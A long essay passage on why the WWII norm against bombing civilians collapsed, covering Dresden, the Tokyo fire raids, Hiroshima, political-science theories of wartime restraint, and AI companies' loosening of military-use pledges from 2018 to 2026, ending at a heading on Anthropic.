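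In December 1944 a German offensive in the Ardennes ended Allied hopes of an early victory. The US Army suffered 74,788 casualties on the western front that month. Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wrote to Carl Spaatz, his strategic bombing commander in Europe, that a superiority of at least five to one ought to bring "much more decisive results". He admitted he didn't know how to get them. Robert Lovett, the assistant secretary of war for air, proposed extending the attacks to smaller German towns.

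Spaatz and his colleagues had resisted such ideas. When the British proposed Thunderclap, a massive attack on Berlin, in the summer of 1944, Spaatz warned Arnold that the RAF wanted the Americans "tarred with the morale bombing aftermath". Ira Eaker, who had led the Eighth until January 1944, objected to Clarion, a plan to attack transport targets across Germany. He wrote that history should never convict the airmen of "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street". Both men worried about how people would later judge the air force, so they had less reason to object to raids they could describe as attacks on railways.

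On 3 February 1945 American bombers struck the center of Berlin, killing nearly 3,000 people. The bombing of Dresden followed, and then Operation Clarion on 22 February.

At the end of January, Spaatz and the British had agreed on new priorities. Oil plants remained the first priority. The second was Berlin, Leipzig, Dresden and other cities where a heavy attack would "cause great confusion in civilian evacuation from the East" and slow German reinforcements. The Wilson Quarterly argues that the Allies were prepared to use refugees as a human wall against the German army, and that the bureaucratic wording helped planners avoid facing this.

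On the night of 13 February, more than 700 British bombers attacked Dresden in two waves, dropping 1,477 tons of high explosives and 1,181 tons of incendiaries. The attack started a firestorm. The next day more than 300 American bombers aimed for the rail yards, but smoke forced most crews to bomb by instrument, and their bombs scattered across the city. More than a third of the American load was incendiaries, which do little damage to rail yards. Another 210 American bombers bombed the city a day later, after failing to reach an oil plant.

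The best estimate is that about 25,000 people died in the bombing of Dresden. Records recovered from the city's archives in 1993 list 21,271 burials in municipal cemeteries. German propagandists had inflated the toll to around 200,000, and David Irving's 1963 book popularized a figure of 135,000. *Firestorm*, a book on the bombing, traces that figure's use in later legal argument.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dresden Legend* (2004), written from an air force viewpoint, defends the attack. Dresden was a major rail junction about 70 miles from the Soviet front, and some 50,000 of its people worked in arms production. These facts make a good case for bombing the rail yards but a weaker one for burning the city. The planners had listed transport targets separately, below the cities where they hoped to cause confusion. By the magazine's own figures, the bombing destroyed or badly damaged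 23 percent of Dresden's industrial buildings and more than half of its houses.

### "Terror bombing" and the official denials

A few days later, after a briefing at Allied headquarters, newspapers reported that the Allies had adopted "deliberate terror bombing of German population centres", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *When infernal visions of hell rained from the night sky*. Headquarters tried to recall the story, and Arnold ordered an investigation.

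Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told the public that there had been "no change in the policy against conducting 'terror bombings'", according to *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* (2014). He had already concluded that the objectives in Dresden had been, "as usual, military in character" when he asked for photographs of the city to establish this.

On 1 March, American headquarters in Europe issued a stricter policy, under which a target counted as a military objective only if it aided the enemy "materially". Davis finds that it made little difference to operations. The Eighth dropped more bombs in March than in any other month of the war and ordered four more raids on cities.

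Officials had reasons to keep talking about precision. Goddard and Larkin argue that airmen had come to believe their service's identity and future independence depended on precision. The American denials, like Franco's after Guernica, suggest that the speakers expected condemnation if they admitted attacking civilians. The denials also made criticism less likely, because the public had few other sources of information about the raids.

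### Fire tests and a change of commander

American leaders had considered burning Japanese cities before the two countries were at war. In November 1941, three weeks before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the army chief of staff, George Marshall, told reporters in confidence that American bombers would set Japan's "paper cities" on fire. In 1943 the army built furnished replicas of German and Japanese workers' housing at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and bombed them repeatedly. The most promising weapon was the M-69, a small bomb that threw out burning napalm, or jellied gasoline, and worked especially well on the Japanese replicas.

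Haywood Hansell, who had helped develop the precision doctrine at the Tactical School, was the first B-29 commander in the Mariana Islands, within range of Tokyo. From November 1944 he sent his crews against aircraft factories from around 30,000 feet. Cloud hid the factories, the winds were often above 100 miles an hour, and few bombs hit. Arnold's staff pressed him to try a large incendiary raid on Nagoya. Hansell protested that this would distract from precision bombing, but he carried out the raid on 3 January 1945. Days later he learned that Curtis LeMay would replace him.

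Hansell's reluctance to use fire was only part of the reason Arnold replaced him. Arnold also wanted quick results from a very expensive aircraft, and LeMay had a reputation for getting them. LeMay began with high-altitude raids too, and for several weeks he did little better than Hansell. Arnold had not ordered him to use a particular method, but LeMay knew that Hansell had lost the command after his precision raids failed.

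### Tokyo and more than sixty other cities

In March LeMay sent his crews in at night, at 5,000 to 9,000 feet, where they avoided the worst winds and used less fuel. He removed most of the bombers' guns so that they could carry more incendiaries. He judged that Japan had few effective night fighters and little anti-aircraft fire suited to that height.

On the night of 9 March, 279 bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiaries on crowded, mostly wooden districts of eastern Tokyo. Strong winds spread the flames across almost 16 square miles. Japanese officials counted about 84,000 dead, but historians most often estimate 100,000, and some put the number higher. The fires left about a million people homeless. LeMay's force lost 14 aircraft.

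LeMay's crews then burned large parts of Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe, and paused only when they ran out of incendiaries. In June, with the largest cities mostly in ruins, he turned to smaller ones. On clear days his crews still attacked factories. By the end of the war, American bombers had attacked 66 Japanese cities, including the two destroyed by atomic bombs.

Goddard and Larkin cite an official American estimate of 333,000 deaths from bombing in Japan. Other estimates run from about 240,000 to 900,000, with the highest extrapolated from interviews with survivors. For Germany, Goddard and Larkin give about 600,000 deaths from British and American bombing, while Overy estimates closer to 350,000.

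General Lauris Norstad, one of Arnold's senior staff officers, was asked off the record about Tokyo and denied that the policy of "pin-point" bombing had changed. The air force said it was destroying industrial targets concentrated in urban areas. Japanese manufacturers did use many small workshops in residential districts. But LeMay's crews aimed at the districts that would burn best, and they could not spare the homes around the workshops.

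### The atomic bombings

At the end of May 1945, a committee chaired by Stimson discussed where to use the atomic bomb. Its members agreed that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but that the best target would be a vital war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The plant allowed them to treat the attack as military, even though hitting the houses would add to its effect.

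On 6 August an American crew dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima, aiming at a bridge near the center of the city. Estimates of deaths by the end of the year range from about 70,000 to 140,000. The second bomb, on 9 August, killed about 40,000 to 80,000 people in Nagasaki. The ranges are wide because the explosions destroyed records, and nobody knows exactly how many soldiers, forced laborers and evacuees were in either city.

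President Truman told the public that the target, Hiroshima, was "a Japanese Army base". The city did have an important army headquarters, but most of the dead were civilians. On 25 July Truman had written in his diary that he had told Stimson to use the bomb on soldiers and military objectives, not women and children. If he meant it, he may have misunderstood what his officials were planning. For those officials, the number of deaths was not unprecedented, because the March raid on Tokyo had killed about as many people in one night.

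### Images of the Japanese and wartime opinion

The historian John Dower studied wartime cartoons, films, songs and military publications in *War Without Mercy* (1986). He found that Americans usually distinguished Nazis from "good Germans" but portrayed the Japanese as a single mass of apes, insects or vermin. In March 1945, the month of the Tokyo raid, the US Marine magazine *Leatherneck* printed a cartoon of a louse with Japanese features and called for the annihilation of its breeding grounds around Tokyo. Dower also found that Japanese propagandists drew Americans and Britons as demons.

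Opinion polls show similar hostility. Three days after Pearl Harbor, about two-thirds of Americans favored bombing Japanese cities. In a December 1944 Gallup poll, 13 percent said they wanted to kill all Japanese people after the war. In army surveys, more than 40 percent of soldiers in some groups said they would really like to kill a Japanese soldier, while fewer than 10 percent said this about a German. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings. These figures don't separate contempt for the Japanese from anger over Pearl Harbor and the mistreatment of prisoners, or from a wish to end the war.

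Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson (1975) tested dehumanization directly. They asked participants to punish groups of problem-solvers for poor decisions by choosing one of ten intensities of electric shock. The shocks weren't real. Participants overheard the experimenter describe the group as perceptive and understanding, or as an "animalistic, rotten bunch", or heard no description. Some participants chose the intensity alone and others as part of a team.

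Participants gave the strongest shocks to groups described as animals and the mildest to groups described in human terms. They also punished more harshly when they shared responsibility, and most harshly when the group was also dehumanized. When shocks failed to improve the decisions, participants sharply increased the shocks for dehumanized groups. Members of an air staff also share responsibility and face pressure to do more when their attacks fail, but unlike the participants, they do not choose targets based on one overheard remark.

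Another problem with the label "animalistic, rotten bunch" is that it calls people bad as well as less than human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, separated the two. They asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. They told some participants his name and described his appearance and personality, but called him only a "man" to the rest. Without these details, participants were more willing to hurt him for money (4.64 against 3.90 on the study's scale), but no more willing to punish him (4.04 against 4.13). The difference between these two effects was only marginally significant.

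In another experiment, people who imagined hurting a stranger for money rated him as less capable of thought and feeling than did people who had not imagined it. Planning to harm someone can therefore cause dehumanization. There is less evidence from real wars. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that little empirical work links dehumanization to mass violence.

### Whether dehumanization explains the burning

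Contempt for the Japanese does not explain the turn to fire, because the Allies burned German cities too. British crews burned Hamburg in 1943, and the Eighth Air Force had been ordering raids on German cities for 17 months when LeMay attacked Tokyo. Dresden burned less than a month before that attack. At Dugway, the army tested its bombs on replicas of German houses as well as Japanese ones.

The different death tolls are also poor evidence of different intentions. At Tokyo, about 60 people died for every ton of bombs, based on the usual estimate of 100,000 deaths. At Dresden, where bombers dropped about 3,900 tons over three days, about six people died per ton. Tokyo's wooden houses, crowded districts and high winds could account for much of that gap even if the attackers felt the same about both populations.

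The Eighth Air Force had adopted the RAF's stricter limits for occupied countries, and its crews could not choose their own secondary targets there. So it mattered a great deal whether civilians belonged to an allied or an enemy nation, even where Americans did not regard the enemy as subhuman. Anger and a desire to punish may explain this better than dehumanization does. Rai and colleagues argue that people who want to punish someone do not need to dehumanize that person first.

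Dehumanization more plausibly weakened resistance to the attacks on Japan. The Dresden raid led to embarrassing headlines for American headquarters, an inquiry and a new written policy. The Tokyo raid killed about four times as many people but led to no comparable review. Goddard and Larkin write that racism and a desire for retribution made Japanese suffering more acceptable to the American public. Part of the difference, though, came from officials having described Dresden as terror bombing and Tokyo as an attack on industry.

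Dower's evidence includes dehumanizing images from the start of the Pacific war, long before the fire raids, so dehumanization was not only an excuse made after the bombing. Such images may have become more useful for excusing the raids as deaths mounted, but LeMay's change of method is easier to explain by weather, failed raids and pressure for results.

### Dissent during the war

In February 1944 George Bell, the Anglican bishop of Chichester, spoke in the House of Lords against the bombing of German cities. He accepted attacks on war industries, even if civilians died, but condemned the obliteration of whole towns and asked whether the government understood what it was doing. Lord Cranborne replied for the government that the RAF did not carry out raids purely for terror, and the bombing continued. Many of Bell's admirers believe the speech kept him from becoming archbishop of Canterbury.

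Churchill, a much more senior critic, objected later. In January 1945 he had pressed for attacks on eastern German cities, but on 28 March he wrote to his military chiefs that it was time to review the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". *Dresden*, an essay on the raid, quotes him as calling the raid "a serious query against the conduct of Allied bombing". Portal objected, and Churchill replaced the minute with a milder one, in which he asked whether area bombing still served Britain's interests, since the Allies would soon need housing in Germany for themselves. The chiefs agreed to end area bombing in April, when the war in Europe had only weeks left and few large German cities remained intact.

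Stimson had similar doubts about Japan, but he did not stop the fire raids. On 6 June he told Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. In the same conversation he worried that the air force might leave no Japanese city intact enough to show what the atomic bomb could do.

Stimson did save one city, Kyoto, a former capital with about a million people and hundreds of temples. The officers choosing targets for the atomic bomb wanted to include it. Stimson struck it from the list, and when they kept proposing it, he took the matter to Truman. He argued that destroying Kyoto would leave the Japanese too bitter to side with the United States against the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed on 24 July, and the planners added Nagasaki to the list.

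## Why this norm collapsed while others held: the record and research since 1945

The governments that burned each other's cities in the Second World War kept almost entirely to their restraint on poison gas. None of the main European belligerents used it in battle, although they had stockpiled it and expected their enemies to use it. Their limits on submarine warfare broke down even sooner than those on bombing. Political scientists have used these differences to test explanations for why restraint in bombing collapsed, and have checked some of the explanations against a century or more of other wars.

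### Gas, submarines and nuclear tests

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Britain, France, Germany and Italy had all joined it by 1939, though Britain and France reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used gas first. Italy nevertheless used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Germany refrained from using gas on the battlefield, but it murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

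In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against Germany. He argued that people had once considered bombing open cities forbidden, but now everybody did it. He called the change "simply a question of fashion", using the collapse of one norm as an argument for dropping another. The chiefs advised against using gas, and Churchill did not pursue it further.

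The rules for submarines were at least as clear as those for gas. The London Protocol of 1936, which Britain and Germany both accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before bringing its passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Following this rule was dangerous because a surfaced submarine is slow and easy to damage. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The United States dropped the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, when its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

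| Restraint | Written rule in 1939 | What Britain and Germany did |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | London Protocol; both had accepted it | Germany broke it on the first day |
| Bombing of civilians | Pledges, but no air warfare treaty in force | Both spared each other's mainland cities until May 1940 |
| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol; both had ratified it | Neither used it in battle |

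A later Cold War restraint failed and then returned in a narrower form. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each announced its own suspension, without a signed agreement. At the end of 1959 the American government said it was free to resume testing, but did not do so then. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb two months later. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It set off dozens of bombs that autumn, including the largest ever exploded, and the United States resumed testing within about two weeks of the first Soviet test.

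In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections a country should accept to settle whether a tremor was a bomb or an earthquake. Countries could detect each other's atmospheric tests from outside, without inspectors. The treaty held through the Cold War, while the United States and the Soviet Union carried out hundreds of tests underground. Verification probably helped, but the treaty also restricted its members less than the moratorium had. Both superpowers had just finished a large round of atmospheric tests and could continue their weapons programs with underground ones.

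### Military culture and the handling of accidents

Accidents happened under all three kinds of wartime restraint, but only some led to escalation. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) attributes the difference to organizational culture, meaning a military service's beliefs about the best way to fight. A service publicizes enemy breaches and presses for escalation when the forbidden method suits those beliefs, and plays down even serious breaches when it doesn't.

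German submarine crews had trained to attack trade and miss no opportunity, and they needed special instructions on the eve of war to explain the London rules. Germany had little to gain from breaking the rules so early, because it had only about 26 ocean-going submarines and could keep only a third of them on station at a time. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought a war on trade required 300. Hitler and the head of the navy did not believe at first that a German submarine had sunk the *Athenia*, but Dönitz, who had trained the crews, thought it quite possible.

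The British navy saw the battleship as the decisive weapon and the submarine as a tool for weaker powers. Its submarine crews had trained to attack warships, and their first accidental victim was another British submarine. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards and surfaced to stop and search it, as the rules required. A German aircraft then drove *Salmon* away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it without warning.

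The two air forces differed in the opposite way. The German air force mainly prepared to support the army, and it did not retaliate when British bombers attacked München Gladbach and the Ruhr in May 1940. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone on the British side had lost his head. The RAF had spent two decades preparing to bomb an enemy's homeland, and Britain answered the stray German bombs on London with a raid on Berlin the next night. Legro doubts that Churchill was simply misled about those bombs. Only twelve aircraft had taken part, killing four people, and Churchill had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. The raid on Berlin is therefore a weaker example of an honest misreading than it first appears.

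Neither side's army liked gas. German commanders wanted to advance quickly, and contaminated ground and heavy chemical supplies would slow them down. The British army was responsible for developing gas weapons, but its traditional regiments looked down on technical officers, and its artillerymen seemed to care more about their horses than about their equipment. The RAF had more use for gas, but in 1944 it did not want to give up bomber space for it.

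British officials also kept quiet about incidents that could have justified using gas:

- In 1940 commanders in the Middle East reported that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. The War Office rejected a public threat of retaliation and ordered that any Italian use receive no publicity.
- In 1942 reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China. The army chose to ignore them, partly because it feared gas attacks on India. The chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.
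- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. About 1,000 civilians died, many of them from the gas, according to Legro. The Allies censored the medical reports instead of blaming Germany.

Legro's comparison counts against the idea that the strength of the written rule decides whether restraint lasts. The submarine rule was backed by a treaty, yet it did not outlast the limits on bombing, which had none. Legro also tests the security dilemma, the theory that states escalate when they fear that an opponent will gain by striking first. Restraint held for gas and failed for bombing, the opposite of what the theory predicts. It predicts escalation with gas, which worked best in a surprise attack, and restraint in bombing, because no single raid in 1940 could do decisive damage.

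But culture is hard to separate from interest. Germany had a much weaker surface fleet than Britain, so its officers had good reason to favor submarines. Legro replies that the British navy did not seriously consider a submarine blockade even though, until the late 1930s, its main expected enemy at sea was Japan, which depended heavily on imports. The American order of December 1941 is harder for him to explain. He writes that the United States, like Britain, neglected the submarine between the wars, yet the U.S. Navy abandoned the limits at once. The navy expected to cut off Japan's imports, and its submarines later sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

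### Desperation and conquest

The British case for bombing German towns grew stronger as other ways of winning disappeared. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) finds this pattern in many other wars. He argues that governments attack civilians when a long war of attrition makes them desperate and they hope the attacks will make the enemy give up, or when they want to seize territory and remove people who might resist or rebel later. His statistical analysis of wars between states from 1816 to 2003 supports both explanations.

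*Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes Downes's data. They cover 100 wars, with low, medium and high estimates of the civilians killed by each side. Downes counted a government as targeting civilians if it bombarded cities indiscriminately, starved people through a blockade or siege, massacred them, or forced them from their homes. This broad definition lets him compare bombing with much older methods, but it also groups together decisions that a government might weigh quite differently.

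In a later paper, *Restraint or Propellant* (2007), Downes found that in wars of attrition democracies kill about as many noncombatants as autocracies do, and perhaps more. Elected leaders answer to voters for the deaths of their own soldiers, which may give them a reason to shift the harm of a war onto enemy civilians. Democracies did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars either.

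Downes also treats military culture and the enemy's race as unimportant, according to *Victims of War*, Strachan's (2008) review of his book on the subject. This view directly contradicts Legro and leaves less room for dehumanization as a cause of the fire raids on Japan. Strachan, a historian of war, objects that Downes wants a single set of explanations for a complex phenomenon. He argues that democracies attacked civilians in both world wars partly because they believed that a suffering population could overthrow a tyrannical government. Desperation alone would not explain why a government thought hurting civilians might work. In Britain, that belief came from theories about morale that the RAF had adopted long before the country was desperate.

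Desperation also doesn't explain why governments used some forbidden methods but not others. In the last months of the war, Germany was losing on every front and had thousands of tons of nerve agent that the Allies had not discovered, yet it did not use gas in battle. One likely reason is that it feared retaliation against German cities, which by then had little protection from the air.

### Treaties, reciprocity and shared expectations

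The American political scientist James Morrow starts from the idea that, as in a repeated game, either mutual restraint or mutual violation can sustain itself. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he argues that restraint requires each side to find it worthwhile to keep the rule as long as the other does, and both to expect each other to follow the same rule. A public treaty can help create that shared expectation, but it cannot make compliance worthwhile for a side that gains more by breaking the rule.

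Morrow opens with an execution in Fukuoka, Japan, where an American fire raid had destroyed 22 percent of the buildings in June 1945. On 15 August, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, officers there beheaded seventeen captured American airmen under a 1942 law that treated air raids on Japan as war crimes. The colonel in charge later testified that the law was meant to stop the raids by frightening American mothers. It had no such effect. The two governments disagreed about what made a raid lawful, so Americans saw the executions as murder rather than as punishment for breaking a rule.

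In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) tested the theory on twentieth-century wars. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it than those that had not, while ratification made no difference to other states' conduct. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified. States generally kept the rules on chemical weapons and generally broke those on targeting civilians, with compliance on the treatment of prisoners somewhere in between. *Order within Anarchy*, the 2014 book in which Morrow developed this work, relates these differences to how much opportunity individuals have to break each rule, since a soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders but can hardly start a gas war alone.

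These results do not show how much a treaty changes behavior, because a democracy may ratify rules it already intends to keep. In that case, ratification predicts good conduct without causing it. Morrow partly accepts this, since he describes a democracy's ratification as a signal of its intentions.

Valentino, Huth and Croco (2011) reached a bleaker conclusion in *Covenants Without the Sword*. They examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not, even when both sides had signed. Their findings differ from Morrow's partly because he compared compliance across many subjects, including gas and prisoners, while they looked only at the killing of civilians, where Morrow also found a poor record. Treaties may therefore do some good overall but very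 little to protect civilians under attack.

Morrow found that violations tend to occur early in a war, whereas Downes's desperation argument implies that they should become more likely as a war drags on. The bombing record offers some support for both, since German aircraft struck Polish towns in the first days of the war and the heaviest Allied raids came in its last two years.

None of the three explanations accounts for every case from the Second World War.

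| Case | Military culture (Legro) | Desperation or conquest (Downes) | Joint ratification (Morrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the *Athenia*, 1939 | Fits | Doesn't fit: the war was hours old | Doesn't fit: both sides had accepted the rule |
| American submarine order, 1941 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit: first day of war | Doesn't fit: both sides had accepted the rule |
| British area bombing | Fits | Fits | Fits: no treaty on air warfare was in force |
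| No gas between Britain and Germany | Fits | Doesn't fit Germany in 1945 | Fits |

The table is a harsh test, because Downes was explaining attacks on civilians, not the choice of weapons, and Morrow's findings are about averages, which a few exceptions cannot refute. Still, all three explanations fit British area bombing, so that case cannot show which of them is right. Britain had a service that believed in bombing, no other way to strike Germany, and no agreed rule about what a bomber could attack. Gas had no service that believed in it, and the rule against it was simple enough for anyone to understand. Schelling's argument about clear lines also implies that such a rule is more likely to hold.

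Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for the restraint on gas, and it surely mattered in Europe. But a 1996 chapter by Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald in *The Culture of National Security* lists wars in which a government did not use gas even though its opponent could not have retaliated with it. The United States did not use gas against Japan, even where gas offered a clear military advantage. Neither country had ratified the Geneva Protocol, so joint ratification cannot explain this restraint either.

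### The norm in Korea

The norm against bombing civilians survived World War II. The Allies tried German and Japanese leaders for atrocities against civilians, although the main tribunals charged nobody with indiscriminate bombing, a charge that would have raised awkward questions about the Allies' own raids. *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* describes about four years in which Americans talked loosely about destroying cities in a future war. Then, in 1949, admirals fighting the air force over the defense budget told Congress that strategic bombing was morally wrong. The secretary of the air force denied that his service favored mass bombing of civilians and defended civilian deaths only as an unavoidable result of attacking industry.

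American policy at the start of the Korean War was correspondingly cautious. In June 1950 Washington authorized attacks in North Korea on airfields, depots, troop columns and other "purely military targets". President Truman and his secretary of state mainly wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet Union, but they seem to have thought that attacks on civilians would provoke it. In July the American bomber commander, Emmett O'Donnell, proposed burning five North Korean industrial cities. Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, refused to go "that far yet". He told O'Donnell to bomb military objectives in those cities with high explosives and said he accepted misses as part of war.

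That restraint lasted about four months. In October the air commander, George Stratemeyer, asked to burn the border city of Sinuiju, which had more than 60,000 people. He argued that it might become North Korea's capital and that a mass attack would impress the Chinese across the river. MacArthur's headquarters replied that the military situation did not require it. In early November Chinese troops entered the fighting, and MacArthur adopted a policy of destroying cities in enemy hands. Sinuiju was among the first targets. Officials still described the raids as attacks on military targets, but that category now included almost any building the enemy might use.

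The turn to firebombing followed a military crisis, as Downes would expect. It also came much faster than in the Second World War, perhaps partly because there was now a precedent. O'Donnell could propose to use the means that had "brought Japan to its knees". British planners in 1940 had no such example and could only guess what bombing a city would achieve.

### Protocol I and precision weapons

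In 1977, governments wrote into a treaty much of what the jurists of 1923 had proposed. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks on civilians as such and defines military objectives as things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers "a definite military advantage". It also prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Another clause restricts area bombing by prohibiting attackers from treating several separate military objectives in a city as one large target.

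The protocol also bans reprisals against civilians. A government that joins it without reservation gives up the condition that France, Britain and Germany all attached to their pledges in 1939. But Britain reserved a right to retaliate when it ratified the protocol in 1998, and the United States has never ratified it. In the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die*, a legal scholar argues that restraint in war still depends on reciprocity even where legal texts deny it. On this view, soldiers who treat prisoners well because "that's what makes us different" also hope that others will recognize them as lawful and deserving of the same treatment.

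More accurate weapons made the rules easier to keep. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* compares 1939 to 1945 with 1990 to 2004. Wrage recalls that early American bomber crews joked they could hit any city, provided it was a big one. Crews with guided weapons can now choose which floor of a building to hit. An air force that can hit a factory has lost one of the main excuses for hitting the town around it. This suggests that law and public opinion became more effective partly because compliance had become easier.

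Goddard and Larkin argue instead that American airmen committed themselves to precision bombing first and adopted the language of sparing civilians afterwards to justify it. This language ended the interwar debate about whether terrorizing civilians could be humane, but it left people judging a raid more by the attacker's procedure than by the number of dead. Such a standard can permit killing on the scale of the fire raids.

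Other scholars whom Goddard and Larkin cite make related criticisms. Sahr Conway-Lanz finds that Americans came to judge harm to civilians by whether their forces intended it. Janina Dill distinguishes between a rule that limits attacks to targets that directly affect the fighting between armies and one that allows attacks on any target whose loss would help win the war. An air force that follows the second rule can hit a power station precisely and still cut off a hospital's electricity.

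Carpenter's figures give this criticism some support. Using Downes's data, she counted all civilian deaths caused by governments that had not deliberately targeted civilians. These made up 17 percent of civilian deaths from 1823 to 1900 and 59 percent from 1990 onward, and their average rose from 84 a year to 1,688. She calls this a rough first cut, and it leaves out accidental deaths in every war where a government also attacked civilians on purpose. Part of the rise in the percentage could also reflect a decline in deliberate killing.

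*The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* rejects the view of some historians that American scruples about bombing civilians vanished in the Second World War. In its account, norms rarely die, because governments that break them usually deny it, and each denial confirms that the rule still applies. The submarine rules also survived being broken. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Dönitz had violated them, though it did not base his sentence on this because Britain and the United States had waged similar campaigns. The rules remained law, but they had not protected the sailors who drowned. By the same measure, the bombing norm survived the Korean War but gave Koreans very little protection.

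### What the bombing record suggests about nuclear weapons

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Scholars call this restraint the nuclear taboo and disagree about whether it rests mainly on moral revulsion or strategic calculation. Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence does not fully explain it, because nuclear powers have also held back against opponents who could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

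If the taboo is mainly moral, it might not prevent a first use by a country facing defeat. Loud condemnation of bombing civilians in 1938 did not stop governments from bombing cities once they thought they needed to. But that condemnation returned after the war and eventually became law, so a moral taboo could recover from a violation, especially if other governments punished the violator and the violator felt obliged to make excuses.

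If the taboo is mainly strategic, governments hold back because they expect nuclear weapons to bring escalation, reprisals or little military benefit, and its survival would depend heavily on how the first use turned out. A disastrous strike would confirm those expectations, but one that won a war quickly and with few losses would undermine them. Other governments might then use nuclear weapons too, much as LeMay repeated the Tokyo method in city after city once it appeared to work.

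More precise weapons could weaken the taboo on either account. Goddard and Larkin point to newer arguments that accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons could be used ethically. A small warhead aimed at an isolated base would kill far fewer people than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, so its use would be easier to justify morally and more tempting militarily. Such use would also replace the simple rule of "no nuclear weapons" with arguments about size, target and expected deaths, and such arguments did little to protect cities from bombing.

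## AI companies' pledges against military use, 2018 to 2026

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in "the business of war", and a few resigned. In June 2018 the company said it would let the contract lapse. It also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

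Like the bombing pledges of 1939, Google's promise depended on a vaguely defined category. It covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Software that finds objects in video has many purposes, so Google could have argued that the rule allowed Maven. In the same announcement, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

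In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Amazon and Microsoft kept bidding. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a successor contract worth up to $9 billion. Google's pledge was still in force, but it did not cover general computing services.

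### OpenAI, Meta and Google loosen their rules

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three large AI companies relaxed their limits on military use.

| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" or "weapons development" | No use to "develop or use weapons" or injure others |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare" or espionage | Same words, with an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors |
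| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violated accepted norms | Likely benefits must "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |

OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to understand and apply. It also said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones.

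Meta lets people download its Llama models, so it cannot stop anyone from using them for war. Days before Meta made an exception to its ban on military use, journalists reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. The ban therefore restrained American agencies more than Chinese ones. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that democratic countries would benefit if American open models outcompeted Chinese ones.

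Google's explanation was similar. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development".

China had never promised to keep AI out of weapons, and none of the three companies had made its limits conditional on Chinese restraint. Competition with China therefore gave the companies a reason to expect more benefit from military work, but they were not responding to a broken promise. Google changed its limits last and drew less attention than it would have by going first, so the other companies' earlier changes may have made its own easier. However, no company cited another's change as its reason, and their internal deliberations are not public.

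The new rules are also harder to check. Outsiders could have spotted a breach of OpenAI's ban on military use from a single army contract, but to show that Google had broken its new rule, they would have to prove that it had weighed benefits and risks badly.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

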